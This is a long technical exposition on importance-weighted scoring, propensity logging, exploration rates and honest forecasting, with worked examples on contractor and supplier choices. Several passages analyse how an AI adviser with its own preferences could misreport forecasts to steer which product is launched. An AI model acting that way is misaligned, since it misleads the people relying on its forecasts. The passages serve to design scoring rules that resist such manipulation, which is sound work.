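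Suppose a city chooses between two contractors. It gives the contract to the one whose shares have the higher price, except that it decides 1% of such contracts by a coin flip and settles bets only on those. Bets on a given contractor therefore count 0.5% of the time. One contractor has a 60% chance of finishing the job properly, but the contract is worth $1 million to it, so it buys enough shares to keep their price at 90 cents. It loses an average of 30 cents a share when the bets count, which makes its expected loss only 0.15 cents a share. The contractor could hold about 660 million shares before its expected loss exceeded its expected gain from the contract.

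Honest traders have little reason to resist. A bet that the contractor will fail costs 10 cents and is worth 40 cents if it counts. The expected gain is 0.15 cents, a 1.5% return on money tied up for as long as the market lasts. If the price were only five cents too high, the return would be below 0.1%, and traders would earn more from a savings account.

The objection is sound if the organiser leaves the stakes as they are, but dividing by the propensity again solves the problem. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) design a market in which traders pay for their shares outright, with no refunds, and a winning share pays $1 divided by the propensity of the action taken. They prove that this is the only fixed payout per share that gives traders the same expected profit as weighted scores.

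In the city's market, importance weighting multiplies the stakes by 1/ε, which is 100, and by another factor of two for the coin flip, so a winning share pays $200. A share in the contractor's success is worth 0.005 × 0.6 × $200, or 60 cents, so the contractor loses 30 cents on average on each one it buys at 90. It can afford about 3.3 million shares, not 660 million. An honest trader who bets against the contractor gains 30 cents on average for every 10 cents spent, so the low exploration rate no longer favours the contractor.

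Some limits on capital remain:

- Someone has to be able to pay the $200. If traders hold a million winning shares, the bill is $200 million. Wang and Pfeiffer show that traders can't lose more than they paid, but the organiser's possible loss has no limit that it can know in advance, because traders may buy any number of shares.
- An honest trader must be able to wait. The bet against the contractor wins about once in 500 decisions. It is profitable on average, but the theory assumes traders who care only about averages, and a trader with a small bankroll may run out first.
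- The contractor can still spend up to what the contract is worth to it. Larger stakes bring the price of manipulation back to what it would be if every bet counted, and other traders still need enough money to bet against it.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take over the first of these burdens for a fee. An insurer would bet only on which action the draw picks, not on its outcome, so it needs no opinion about contractors. It could spread its risk over many separate draws, though not if one decision is much larger than the rest. Without an insurer, a limited budget sets a minimum exploration rate. In Chen and colleagues' 2011 scheme, the chooser works out the most it could owe on an action before weighting, then divides that by its budget to get the lowest propensity it can afford. If it might owe $10,000 and has $1 million, it must take the action at least 1% of the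 time.

An AI adviser that learns from scores has no bankroll, and multiplying its score by 200 costs nobody any money. But the part of the objection about outside stakes still applies. Chen and colleagues assume that experts have no preferences about which action the chooser takes, and weighting doesn't protect the chooser if an adviser does have such preferences. In the kettle example, the adviser can reverse the ranking with the smallest loss of points by reporting about 0.375 for both products, with the toaster just ahead. This lowers its weighted total by only 0.031 and raises the toaster's chance of a launch from 10% to 90%. An adviser would do it if launching the toaster were worth more than about 0.04 points to it. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise that threshold tenfold, but the closer two actions are in quality, the fewer points an adviser loses by swapping them.

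### Removing luck from the score

Boeken and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no weights. For a forecast f and a true chance q, the expected Brier penalty is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term makes an adviser prefer the toaster, and it cancels out between Hudson's competing advisers. Boeken and colleagues estimate the first term, which they call the divergence, directly from repeated outcomes.

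Suppose the company launches a product in n towns and it succeeds in a share m of them. The estimated divergence is

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The first part compares the forecast with the observed success rate. That rate differs from q by luck, which makes the first part too large on average, and the second part subtracts exactly that average excess. If the adviser gave the toaster a 0.25 chance of success and it succeeds in three towns out of ten, the estimate is 0.0025 − 0.0233, or about −0.02. A forecast of 0.60 would get about 0.07, which is worse because lower estimates are better. An estimate can be negative by chance, but the average is zero for a correct forecast and positive for any other. With several products, the company averages the estimates, weighting each by how often it launched that product.

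The company needs at least two results for each product, because the formula divides by zero if there is only one. Beyond that, the number of results doesn't affect the incentive. Boeken and colleagues prove that an adviser that minimises its expected divergence will be correct about every action the chooser might take. This is true even if the chooser never explores, a case in which weighted scores can fail altogether. But the adviser then has no reason to be honest about the actions that the chooser rejects. In the kettle example, the adviser would neither gain nor lose by making the kettle sound worse than it is.

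Exploration without weighting also gives the adviser a reason not to misreport, though a weaker one. If the company launches the kettle in 10% of cases after a forecast of 0.20, the misreport adds 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 to the expected divergence, compared with 0.09 under weighted scoring. But without weights, nobody has to divide by a small number or know the propensities. That helps when a person makes the choice and can't say how likely she was to choose otherwise. Boeken and colleagues note that if the chooser has to estimate the propensities, it is unclear whether any unbiased version of the weighted score exists. In their simulations with 2 to 46 decisions, weighted scores with estimated propensities were biased in small samples, and the bias faded as the samples grew. A chooser that makes the random draw itself knows the propensities, so it avoids this problem.

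Estimating the divergence removes the reward for predictability but not a hidden confounder, which Boeken and colleagues assume is absent. With the trick coin and ε at 5%, the flips of B come up heads 98% of the time, and the forecast with the lowest divergence is 0.98.

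## What has to be recorded for the weights to be right?

Importance weighting works only if the chooser divides each score by its actual probability of choosing that action. Nobody can recover that probability from the outcome, so the chooser has to record it when it decides, with enough detail for someone else to check it.

### What a log entry contains

| Entry | Why it belongs in the log from the start |
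|---|---|
| Situation: every fact the adviser and the chooser used | Other programs keep updating prices and customer records, so a later lookup may return different facts |
| Candidate actions | The list changes from case to case, and the propensities depend on it |
| Forecast for every candidate | An updated adviser would give different forecasts for the same case |
| Propensity of every candidate | It depends on the forecasts, the exploration rate and what the chooser knew at that moment |
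| Random draw: the random number or its seed, and whether the draw settled the choice | An auditor can repeat the draw and pick out the random rounds |
| Action carried out | It may differ from the action drawn |
| Outcome | It arrives later, so the decision needs a unique key that links the two |
| Waiting time for the outcome | A limit fixed in advance stops quick outcomes from counting more than slow ones |

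The weighted score uses only three of these entries: the outcome, the forecast for the action taken, and the propensity for that action. The others make it possible to check whether the propensity was right.

### The trick coin again

As in the trick coin example, the propensity must account for everything the chooser used. If the chooser knows which kind of coin B is and explores 5% of the time, B's propensity is 0.975 for a heads coin and 0.025 for a tails coin. If the log records only B's overall selection rate, about 0.585, weighting by that rate leaves the best-scoring forecast at 0.98 instead of 0.59.

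When a human chooser can't state her propensities, the log should at least record which rounds were decided by the random draw, so that the adviser can be scored on those rounds alone. This works only if she abides by the result of the draw.

### How logs go wrong

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a general system that Microsoft built for this kind of learning. From early 2016 the service chose news stories for the MSN homepage, with an exploration rate of 33%. As soon as the program chose a story, it logged the situation, the story and the story's probability of being chosen, all under a unique key. Clicks arrived separately with the same key. The service waited ten minutes for a click in every case and recorded the default outcome if none came. It also seeded its random number generator with the key,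 so engineers could repeat any draw.

Agarwal and colleagues introduced several of the failures that led to this design into real MSN data, trained a selection rule on the faulty data, and compared its estimated performance with its performance on clean test data. With correct data, the two figures were always within 5% of each other.

| Planted fault | Estimated and tested performance differ by a factor of |
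|---|---|
| Someone overrides 10% of the choices, and the log pairs the new story with the old probability | 3.0 |
| The description of the situation includes which story the program chose | 8.7 |
| User demographics are available at only one of the two stages, decision or training | 2.4 |
| Browsing histories change after the decision in 20% of cases | 1.2 |
| Clicks on two popular stories arrive before the rest | 1.3 |

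The first fault arose because MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place, for example when news broke. Suppose the program had given that story a 2% chance of appearing. If the log records the story with that 2%, each click on it counts 50 times, although the story was certain to appear.

**Filters after the draw** cause the same trouble. Suppose a program picks one of ten actions with equal probability, and a safety filter then replaces three of them with a default action, which is one of the other seven. The default now has a propensity of 0.4. If the program logs 0.1, the default's results get four times the weight they should. The program can avoid this by applying the filter before the draw or, if the filter is a fixed rule, by calculating the true probability.

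Large advertising systems often can't do either. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain that at Meta, auctions, audience rules and other steps intervene between the ranking of advertisements and what a user sees. Propensities in such systems are typically neither logged nor well defined. As a workaround, they replay several candidate ranking rules on past visits to see which advertisements each would have shown. They train a classifier to tell these advertisements from those in the log, and its output indicates how under-represented each kind is in the log. They then train a model of clicks that gives more weight to the under-represented kinds, and use it to compare the rules. On production traffic, this method picked better rules than an unweighted model did.

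The method assumes that an advertisement shown in a given situation has the same chance of a click whichever rule selected it. This means assuming there is no hidden confounder, which is plausible when an automated ranking chose the advertisements and much less plausible when a manager with private information did. The method also can't supply outcomes for advertisements that rarely appear in the log. When a rule would show many of these, Malmir and colleagues recommend a live randomised test.

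Many researchers have to settle for **probabilities reconstructed afterwards**. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) estimates, from educational records, how likely the teaching software was to make each choice. The paper calls for deliberate exploration and for publishing a description of the original selection rule along with the data. A reconstruction can use only what is in the log. If the log omits the kind of coin, even a perfect statistical model gives coin B a propensity of 0.585 in every round.

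Reconstructed propensities can give the wrong weights even when nothing is missing from the record. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) points out that unbiased estimates of propensities can still produce biased weights, because the weights are ratios. Suppose the true propensity is 0.10, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The estimate is right on average, but the resulting weights, 20 and 6.7, average 13.3 instead of the correct 10.

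**Missing outcomes** do little harm if the log shows why they are missing. The advertising company Criteo released a dataset that kept every advertisement that someone clicked but only a random 10% of the rest. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, corrected for this by counting each unclicked advertisement ten times, which is importance weighting for the chance that a record was kept. The same correction is impossible for a survey that unhappy customers ignore at an unknown rate. If the log counts only clicks within ten minutes, the adviser should forecast clicks within ten minutes, because any later click is recorded as no click.

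### A simple audit

There is a quick check on the propensities. For each action, take all the rounds in which it was a candidate. Count 1 divided by its propensity if the chooser took it and 0 if not, and average the results:

(1/n) Σ 1{action taken} / propensity ≈ 1.

An action with a propensity of 0.1 contributes a weight of 10 about one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average is about 1. In the filter example, the default action, whose propensity is falsely recorded as 0.1, would average 4, and the three blocked actions would average 0.

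Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, found this kind of check to be one of the most critical steps in their work on a commercial search engine. They compared the number of times each action occurred with the number its logged propensities implied. A second test also uses the rounds in which the action wasn't taken. If p is the action's logged propensity in a round, the test counts 1/p when the chooser takes the action and 1/(1 − p) when it doesn't, and these values should average 2. They warn that the tests detect only some faults.

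In the coin example, if the log gives B a propensity of 0.585 in every round, B's average is exactly 1 and the audit misses the error. The error appears when the rounds are split by type of coin, because the average is then 1.67 for heads coins and 0.04 for tails coins. So auditors should repeat the check within groups defined by anything the chooser might have used. They can't do this for information nobody recorded. The audit also doesn't use outcomes, so it wouldn't catch a click recorded under the wrong decision.

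The average also varies by chance. Its standard error over n rounds is √((1/p − 1)/n) when the propensity is always p. For an action with a propensity of 0.025 in 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.06, so an average of 0.9 would be unremarkable.

When propensities are very small, the audit tends to give a result below 1, because the sample may not include the rare choices with very large weights. Lefortier and colleagues found this problem in the Criteo data. The available products differed between banners, so they used a more general check that applies to any new selection rule. For each record, they divided the rule's probability of choosing the logged banner by the logged propensity, then averaged the results, which should also give 1. For a rule that chose uniformly at random, the average was 0.98 for banners with one product and 0.93 for banners with two, despite tens of millions of records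 for each.

There is no agreed threshold for rejecting a log. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) suggests also computing the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each record's weight. It recommends rejecting an estimate if the effective sample size is less than 1% of the number of records.

### When a language model makes the draw

A language model can make a random choice by writing the name of an action or a whole plan. It draws each token (a word or part of a word) in turn from a probability distribution, so the propensity of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the draws are, change those probabilities, so the log must contain the probabilities after the settings are applied.

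Developers usually generate text with one program, the inference engine, and train the model with another, the training engine. Both load the same model but do the arithmetic differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The correct divisor is the probability in the inference engine, which made the draw, so that number has to be recorded rather than recomputed later in the training engine.

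The gap is usually tiny. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured an average of 0.0008 nats per token for a standard inference engine (a nat is a unit of difference in the natural logarithm of probability). This hardly matters for a one-word action, but the gaps add up over longer ones. At the same rate, a 1,000-token plan would have a total gap of 0.8 nats, so the recomputed propensity would typically be too low by a factor of about 2.2, and the weight too high by the same factor. Low-precision arithmetic or an outdated copy of the model can widen the gap.

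Averages also hide a few large errors. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, study training in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. The usual correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio k of its training probability to its inference probability. They show that

k = p + (1 − p)·eᵈ,

where p is the training probability and d is the difference between the two engines' log-odds. If d is 3, a token with p = 0.99 has a ratio of only 1.19, while a token with p = 0.01 has a ratio of almost 20. The largest discrepancies come from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding difference can change the route. For one such model, the upper bound on the exact correction's error was more than twenty times the bound without any correction. The exact weights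 are right on average, but a handful of tokens dominate them, so Yu and colleagues cap the largest ones. (The next section deals with capping.)

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the damage caused by mismatched probabilities by building an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match the training engine's. In two runs that differed only in this mismatch, the model's training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with a standard engine, but reached 0.753 with the matching engine.

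The paper also compares recomputed with recorded probabilities, using a smaller model and a method that takes several training steps on each batch of answers. Reward eventually collapsed to nearly zero with recomputed probabilities and fell to about 0.4 with recorded ones, while the matching engine kept it around 0.93. Reward still fell with the recorded probabilities because the training engine calculated the updates, and some of them did not carry over to the engine that writes the answers. Weighted scoring of an adviser's forecasts doesn't have this second problem, because it needs only the probability of the draw, and the recorded value is the right one for that.

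A saved seed is less useful here than in an ordinary program because an inference engine's results may change with the number of requests it processes at once. The easiest solution is to have the language model supply the forecasts and a few lines of ordinary code draw the action from a list with stated probabilities.

### When a person overrides the advice

Often the program can randomise only its recommendation, and a person decides whether to follow it. The propensity is then known for the recommendation but not for the action. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) treats the person's private information as a hidden confounder. The learner in *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (2017) observes both the action it assigned and the one someone applied.

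Dividing by the recommendation's propensity still correctly shows what happens when the program recommends an action. To learn about the action itself, economists use the random recommendation as an instrument, meaning something that shifts the action and affects the outcome in no other way. The estimator has two lines:

effect of recommending = average outcome with the recommendation − average outcome without it

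effect of acting = effect of recommending ÷ (share who act with the recommendation − share who act without it)

Suppose a program flips a coin to decide whether to recommend a company's old supplier or its new one. The purchasing manager uses the new supplier only when the program recommends it, and she follows 60% of those recommendations.

| | Program recommends old | Program recommends new |
|---|---|---|
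| Orders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sent to the new supplier | 0 | 600, of which 390 arrive on time |
| Sent to the old supplier | 1,000, of which 500 arrive on time | 400, of which 230 arrive on time |
| On time overall | 50% | 62% |

Recommending the new supplier adds 12 percentage points, so using it adds 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points. Comparing the two suppliers' deliveries directly gives 65% against 52%, a difference of 13 points.

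The company can also work out both probabilities that an adviser should forecast for these orders. The new supplier delivers 65% of them on time. Because the program chose at random, the company can infer that the manager would have refused the new supplier on about 400 of the 1,000 orders in the first column, and that about 230 of those arrive on time. The other 600 include the remaining 270 on-time deliveries, so the old supplier's on-time rate on the orders she would have switched is 45%.

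The 20 points apply only to orders where the manager follows the recommendation. Suppose she refuses when she knows the new supplier would do worse, delivering 52.5% of those orders on time against the old supplier's 57.5%. Over all orders, the new supplier would then deliver 60% on time and the old one 50%, so switching every order would add 10 points. We can't learn this from the log, because the new supplier never handles the orders where she refuses.

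Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, sets out what it takes to extend the result to every case. In each situation, the difference between the actions must be the same on average for people who respond differently to recommendations. The average outcome after each recommendation is then a mixture of the actions' average outcomes, and solving the equations gives each action's result. Here they are

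0.50 = old
0.62 = 0.6 × new + 0.4 × old,

which puts the new supplier at 70%, ten points above its true rate. The assumption fails because the manager refuses exactly when the new supplier is a poor choice.

Even the narrower result needs several conditions:

- **The recommendation must be random.** *Mind the Gap* (2023) notes that a recommendation can't serve as an instrument if it is just the output of a predictive model.
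- It must affect the outcome only through the action. If a recommendation also prompts the manager to phone the supplier and chase the order, the estimator credits the supplier with the effect of the phone call.
- Nobody may do the opposite of what the program recommends because it recommends it. McLaughlin and Spiess make a similar assumption, that recommendations can only move people towards the recommended action.
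- Enough people must comply. If only 5% did, an error of one point in the first line would become 20 points in the second. Della Penna's algorithm avoids claims about the actions while the compliance data are too uncertain.

A company that intends to leave the manager in charge may not need to know the effect of the action. In Della Penna's example, a clinician can see which of two equally common conditions a patient has, but the program can't. Recommending that the clinician use her own judgement succeeds every time, while imposing either treatment on everyone succeeds half the time, so the effect of the recommendation is the better guide there. If the company plans to automate the decision, it needs to know the effect of the action. It also can't assume that people's overrides are well informed. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people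 assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16.

Compliance can also change as people gain experience. The manager may come to trust the program too much or start ignoring it, and either habit may affect what she does on days without advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that such adaptation can bias estimates of a tool's benefit. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the problem. They propose randomising people instead of cases. Some would always have the tool, some never would, and the rest would start or stop using it at different times. For such a trial, the log must also record who made each decision and how much advice that person had already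 seen.

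## How much exploration is enough, and what does it cost?

Correct weights make an estimate right on average, but any single estimate can still be far off. If the chooser takes an action only once in a hundred decisions, each result of that action counts a hundred times, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. The larger the likely error, the more decisions it takes before anyone can rely on a forecast.

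### How many decisions a forecast needs

Suppose an action succeeds with probability p, and the chooser takes it with the same propensity π in each of n decisions. The weighted estimate of p counts 1/π for each success of that action and 0 for every other decision, then divides the total by n. A single decision contributes 1/π with probability πp, so its average is p. The average of its square is πp/π² = p/π. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance of one decision, and dividing by n gives the variance of the estimate:

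(p/π − p²)/n.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error. The table takes an action that succeeds 59% of the time, like coin B, and asks how many decisions bring the standard error down to five percentage points. (The last column uses a variant that the next few paragraphs explain.)

| Propensity | Decisions needed, plain weights | Decisions needed, self-normalised |
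|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 333 | 194 |
| 0.1 | 2,200 | 970 |
| 0.01 | 23,500 | 9,700 |

An error of five points makes the estimate fairly imprecise, since the true rate could easily be 50% or 68%. Halving the error takes four times as many decisions.

Small propensities are common because the exploration rate is divided among the actions. If a share ε of the decisions are made by a uniform draw over K actions, each unfavoured action has a propensity of ε/K. With ten actions and an exploration rate of 10%, the propensity is 0.01, as in the bottom row of the table. With a hundred actions and the same rate, it is 0.001, and the plain estimate needs about 236,000 decisions.

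Advice about a series of steps is even harder, because the propensities multiply. If a program makes seven choices in a row and each has a propensity of one half, the whole plan's propensity is 1/128. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) notes that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps.

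### Three ways to reduce the noise

The plain estimate is noisy partly because it divides by the expected number of tries rather than the actual number. In 10,000 decisions with a propensity of 0.01, the expected number of tries is 100. Suppose the chooser takes the action 115 times and 68 of those tries succeed. The plain estimate is 68 / 100, or 68%, although only 59% of the tries succeeded. The estimate can even exceed 100% if more than 100 tries succeed.

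A **self-normalised** estimate divides by the total of the weights instead:

Σ(weight × outcome) / Σ(weight).

When the propensity is fixed, this estimate is successes divided by tries, or 68/115 in the example. Its variance is about p(1 − p)/(nπ), which gives the smaller figures in the table. In general the estimate has a slight bias, because it is a ratio of two random quantities, but the bias shrinks as data accumulate.

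*Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) found in simulations that self-normalising reduced errors in some settings with very large weights, but made little difference or did slight harm in others. The trick coin shows how it can hurt. Suppose the chooser knows which kind of coin B is and explores 20% of the time. Estimating the heads rate to within five points then takes 123 rounds with plain weights and 615 with self-normalised ones. Every head comes from a heads coin, which has a weight of only 1/0.9, so the large weights never enter the plain estimate. For the tails rate, the plain estimate needs about 1,570 rounds, while the self-normalised one still needs 615.

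Using only the random rounds would take about 970, because it discards the deliberate flips. If the chooser never takes an action deliberately, the random rounds contain all the data on that action.

**Clipping** caps the weights, as Yu and colleagues did with token probabilities. If the propensity is 0.01 and the cap is 50, the standard error falls by half. But every result also counts half as much as it should, so an action that succeeds 59% of the time appears to succeed 29.5% of the time. More data doesn't remove this bias. *Double Clipping* (2023) finds that the bias is downward and proposes a second limit on the weights to offset it, but gives no method for choosing the two limits.

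A **doubly robust** estimate starts from a prediction and uses the weights only to correct it, as *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes. If a model predicts a success rate of m, each decision contributes

m + (y − m)/π if the chooser took the action, and m if it didn't.

This estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are correct, hence the name. With a propensity of 0.01, even predicting 50% for every case cuts the decisions needed from 23,500 to about 10,000. Predicting each outcome from the facts of the case can reduce the number further.

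### Do these methods keep an adviser honest?

An estimator with low variance can still make a bad scoring rule, because the adviser's forecasts may influence the weights.

| Method | Bias of the estimate | Is honesty still the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | None | Yes |
| Self-normalised | Small, fades with more data | Only when the score covers enough decisions |
| Clipped | Persists | Not in general |
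| Doubly robust | None if the propensities are right | Yes, if the prediction is fixed before the draw |

In the earlier example, the company launches the product with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The kettle has a 50% chance of success and the toaster 25%, and the adviser considers reporting 20% for the kettle. If the company self-normalises the score after a single launch, the weight cancels out, leaving the unweighted score, under which the adviser gains from this misreport. The gain disappears only when the company averages over at least five launches. For subtler misreports, it takes slightly more launches.

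If the company clips the weights, the adviser can again gain by talking down the less predictable product, however many launches there are. With a cap of 3, for example, the less favoured product's score counts only 30% as much as it should. An honest adviser expects a total score of −0.25 − 0.3 × 0.1875, or about −0.31, while a misreporting one expects −0.1875 − 0.3 × 0.34, or about −0.29.

Capping the weights also brings back some of the confounding. In the coin example with 5% exploration, a flip of a tails coin should count 40 times. If the chooser caps the weights at 10, the best-scoring forecast for coin B is 0.85 instead of 0.59.

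The doubly robust method avoids both problems. The chooser predicts the score that each forecast will earn and credits the adviser with those predictions. For the action it takes, it also adds the weighted difference between the actual and predicted scores. This correction cancels any prediction error on average, so the adviser's expected total is the same as with plain weights.

### Setting the cost against the benefit

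Exploration costs the exploration rate times the average loss from choosing at random. Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, write the expected loss per decision as

ε × (loss from a random action) + (1 − ε) × (loss from the action with the best forecast).

Raising ε increases the loss now, but the extra data improve later forecasts and so reduce the second kind of loss.

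Take the company whose old supplier delivers half its orders on time. Suppose the company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a new supplier would deliver 60% on time and a three-in-four chance that it would deliver only 40%. The company assigns a share ε of the next 2,000 orders at random, with half of that share going to the new supplier. It then picks one supplier for the following 8,000 orders, and switches only if the trial results make the new supplier more likely than not to be the better one.

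Each trial order costs an average of 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05 on-time deliveries. At an exploration rate of 10% there are about 100 trial orders, so the trial costs 5 deliveries. The company switches if at least 52 of the 100 arrive on time, which has a 95.8% chance of happening if the newcomer is better and a 1.0% chance if it is worse. Switching gains or loses 800 deliveries. The expected net gain is therefore

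0.25 × 0.958 × 800 − 0.75 × 0.010 × 800 − 5 ≈ 181 on-time deliveries.

| Exploration rate | Trial orders | Chance of adopting a better newcomer | Chance of adopting a worse one | Net gain in on-time deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 38% | 5% | 43 |
| 5% | 50 | 84% | 3% | 147 |
| 10% | 100 | 96% | 1% | 181 |
| 20% | 200 | over 99% | 0.1% | 189 |
| 50% | 500 | over 99% | under 0.1% | 175 |
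| 100% | 1,000 | over 99% | under 0.1% | 150 |

The company loses much more by exploring too little than by exploring too much, mainly because it can apply what it learns to 8,000 later orders. Exploration rates from 10% to 50% come close to the best result, while a rate of 1% misses most of the benefit. If there were only 80 later orders, the 10% trial would still lose 5 deliveries but would gain fewer than 2.

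The example also assumes that a bad choice can, at worst, make a delivery late. An average is a poor guide when one random action could ruin the company, a problem discussed in the next section.

### How quickly exploration can fade

Exploring at a constant rate still reduces the chooser's rewards after the adviser has learned all it needs. In Wang and Pfeiffer's urn simulations, rewards stayed below the ideal for this reason even once the forecasts were almost perfect. A natural remedy is to explore less as the data build up, but the rate can fall only so fast.

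In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a minimum for the number of times a good rule must try an inferior action. Suppose one supplier delivers 50% of orders on time and another 60%. After m orders from the worse supplier, about half have arrived on time. If that supplier were really slightly better than 60%, such a poor record would have a probability of roughly e^(−mD), where

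D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020.

Abandoning the better supplier could lead to a loss proportional to T over T orders. A rule that does well whichever supplier is better must therefore reduce the chance of that mistake to about 1/T. This requires mD ≈ ln T, or about 49 × ln T tries.

That is about 450 tries in 10,000 orders and 680 in a million. A constant exploration rate of 10% sends the worse supplier 500 of the 10,000 orders but 50,000 of the million. The theorem covers rules whose total loss grows more slowly than any power of T in every possible world. It describes long-run behavior, so the figures of 450 and 680 are only a guide.

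Rules that come close to the minimum use the results so far to decide which action needs another try. Some of them involve no random draw, which leaves nothing to weight by. A simpler approach, explore-then-commit, tries every action equally often for a while and then sticks with the best. With two actions and m tries of each, the estimates are off by about 1/√m, so the chooser could lose about that much on every later decision. Leaving out constant factors, the total loss is at most about

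m + T/√m.

This is smallest when m is proportional to T^(2/3), and the total loss is then also proportional to T^(2/3). For 10,000 decisions, T^(2/3) is about 460, or 4.6% of them. For a million it is 10,000, or 1%. If the number of decisions ahead is unknown, the total loss can grow at the same rate if ε falls in proportion to 1/t^(1/3), where t is the number of decisions so far.

The T^(2/3) figure is for the worst case, where the difference between the actions is just small enough to be hard to detect, whereas Lai and Robbins's minimum is for a fixed difference. The best methods' worst-case loss grows only about as fast as √T, which is 1,000 for a million decisions. Uniform draws do worse because they select clearly inferior actions as often as nearly optimal ones.

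Inverse gap weighting is a compromise that still chooses the action at random. In its usual form, an action whose forecast is d below the best of K forecasts gets a probability of 1/(K + γd), and the best action gets the rest. With ten actions and γ = 200, an action two percentage points behind has a probability of about 7%, while one 50 points behind has less than 1%. The chooser can calculate and record every probability. *The Explore-Exploit Tradeoff Redefined* extends this method so that it explores enough to estimate the actions' effects reliably while keeping losses low.

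### Good choices or good forecasts

*Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* (Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) studies the trade-off between keeping losses low and measuring every action's effect. An experiment that minimises lost reward rarely tries the worse actions, so it has little statistical power to measure how much worse they are. The paper characterises the designs for which improving on one aim means doing worse on the other, and gives a method that can favour either.

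In the two-supplier example, trying the worse supplier m times loses 0.1 × m on-time deliveries and leaves a standard error of about 0.5/√m in its forecast. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many tries and quadruples the loss. For example, 100 tries lose 10 deliveries and leave an error of 5 percentage points, while 400 tries lose 40 deliveries and leave an error of 2.5 points.

If the company tries the worse supplier only as often as Lai and Robbins's minimum requires, its forecast for that supplier improves extremely slowly. After 10,000 orders, the error is about 2.4 points. Halving it takes four times as many tries, and because the number of tries grows with the logarithm of the number of orders, the company would have to place 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, orders.

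A chooser who wants to know how much worse the alternatives are, perhaps because one of them is cheaper, therefore has to explore more. The size of the effect also matters in clinical trials. Because trials usually enrol patients in a few large groups, a later version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* adds a design that adjusts only between groups. *Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) adds participants' privacy as a third aim that competes with the other two.

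### What companies do

Che and McInerney, whose co-authors include researchers at Netflix, report that companies often set their exploration rates ad hoc or by precedent rather than deriving them from this theory. Their method predicts how much the data from each possible rate would improve later choices, picks the best schedule of rates, and revises it after every batch of results. In their experiments with recommendation data, the best schedule depended heavily on how many users arrived in each batch, and simple rules of thumb sometimes beat schedules derived from theory.

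Published rates tend to be around 10%, though the MSN homepage used 33%:

- **Airbnb** explores 10% of the time when it chooses a cover photo for a listing. Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues (2026), in *OptiCover*, explain that the draw is uniform over photos that have already passed checks for quality and for whether they fairly represent the property. This keeps the cost of a random choice down.
- **A large Android app store** in Asia permanently reserves 10% of its users for exploration, according to *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026). Half of them always see one advertisement above their search results. The rest are in five groups, each with 1% of all users, that see between two and six.
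- **Kuaishou**, a Chinese video service, occasionally inserts a randomly chosen video at a random place in a user's feed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ConAlign*, describe this as a permanent part of the system, with a probability deliberately low enough to have little effect on users.

A 1% share can be enough to detect small effects when there are enough users. In the app store's 66-day experiment, which preceded the permanent scheme, each 1% group had about 505,000 people, enough to detect that showing a second advertisement cut installations per user by 1.4%. Six advertisements raised revenue per user by 43% but cut installations by 5%.

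Airbnb trained its forecasting model on five weeks of exploration data, and using the forecasts to choose photos raised homepage engagement by 1.5%. The company also tried Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Over 18 days, Thompson sampling did worse than following the model, although the gap shrank by about half. When Airbnb applied the model to all search results, clicks rose by 0.32%, but the number of people who booked did not rise significantly.

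Pinterest tested how much its exploration data helps. Its system for choosing between versions of an advertisement usually shows the one with the best forecast, and otherwise picks at random among the rest. *PinDCO* (2026) reports that when engineers replaced the exploration data with an equal amount of ordinary data, the model's improvement over a simple rule on one measure of accuracy fell from 0.171% to 0.164%. The loss was small, but the test used ordinary production traffic. If the system chose most of the versions in that traffic for their forecasts, the test could have missed errors about versions it rarely shows.

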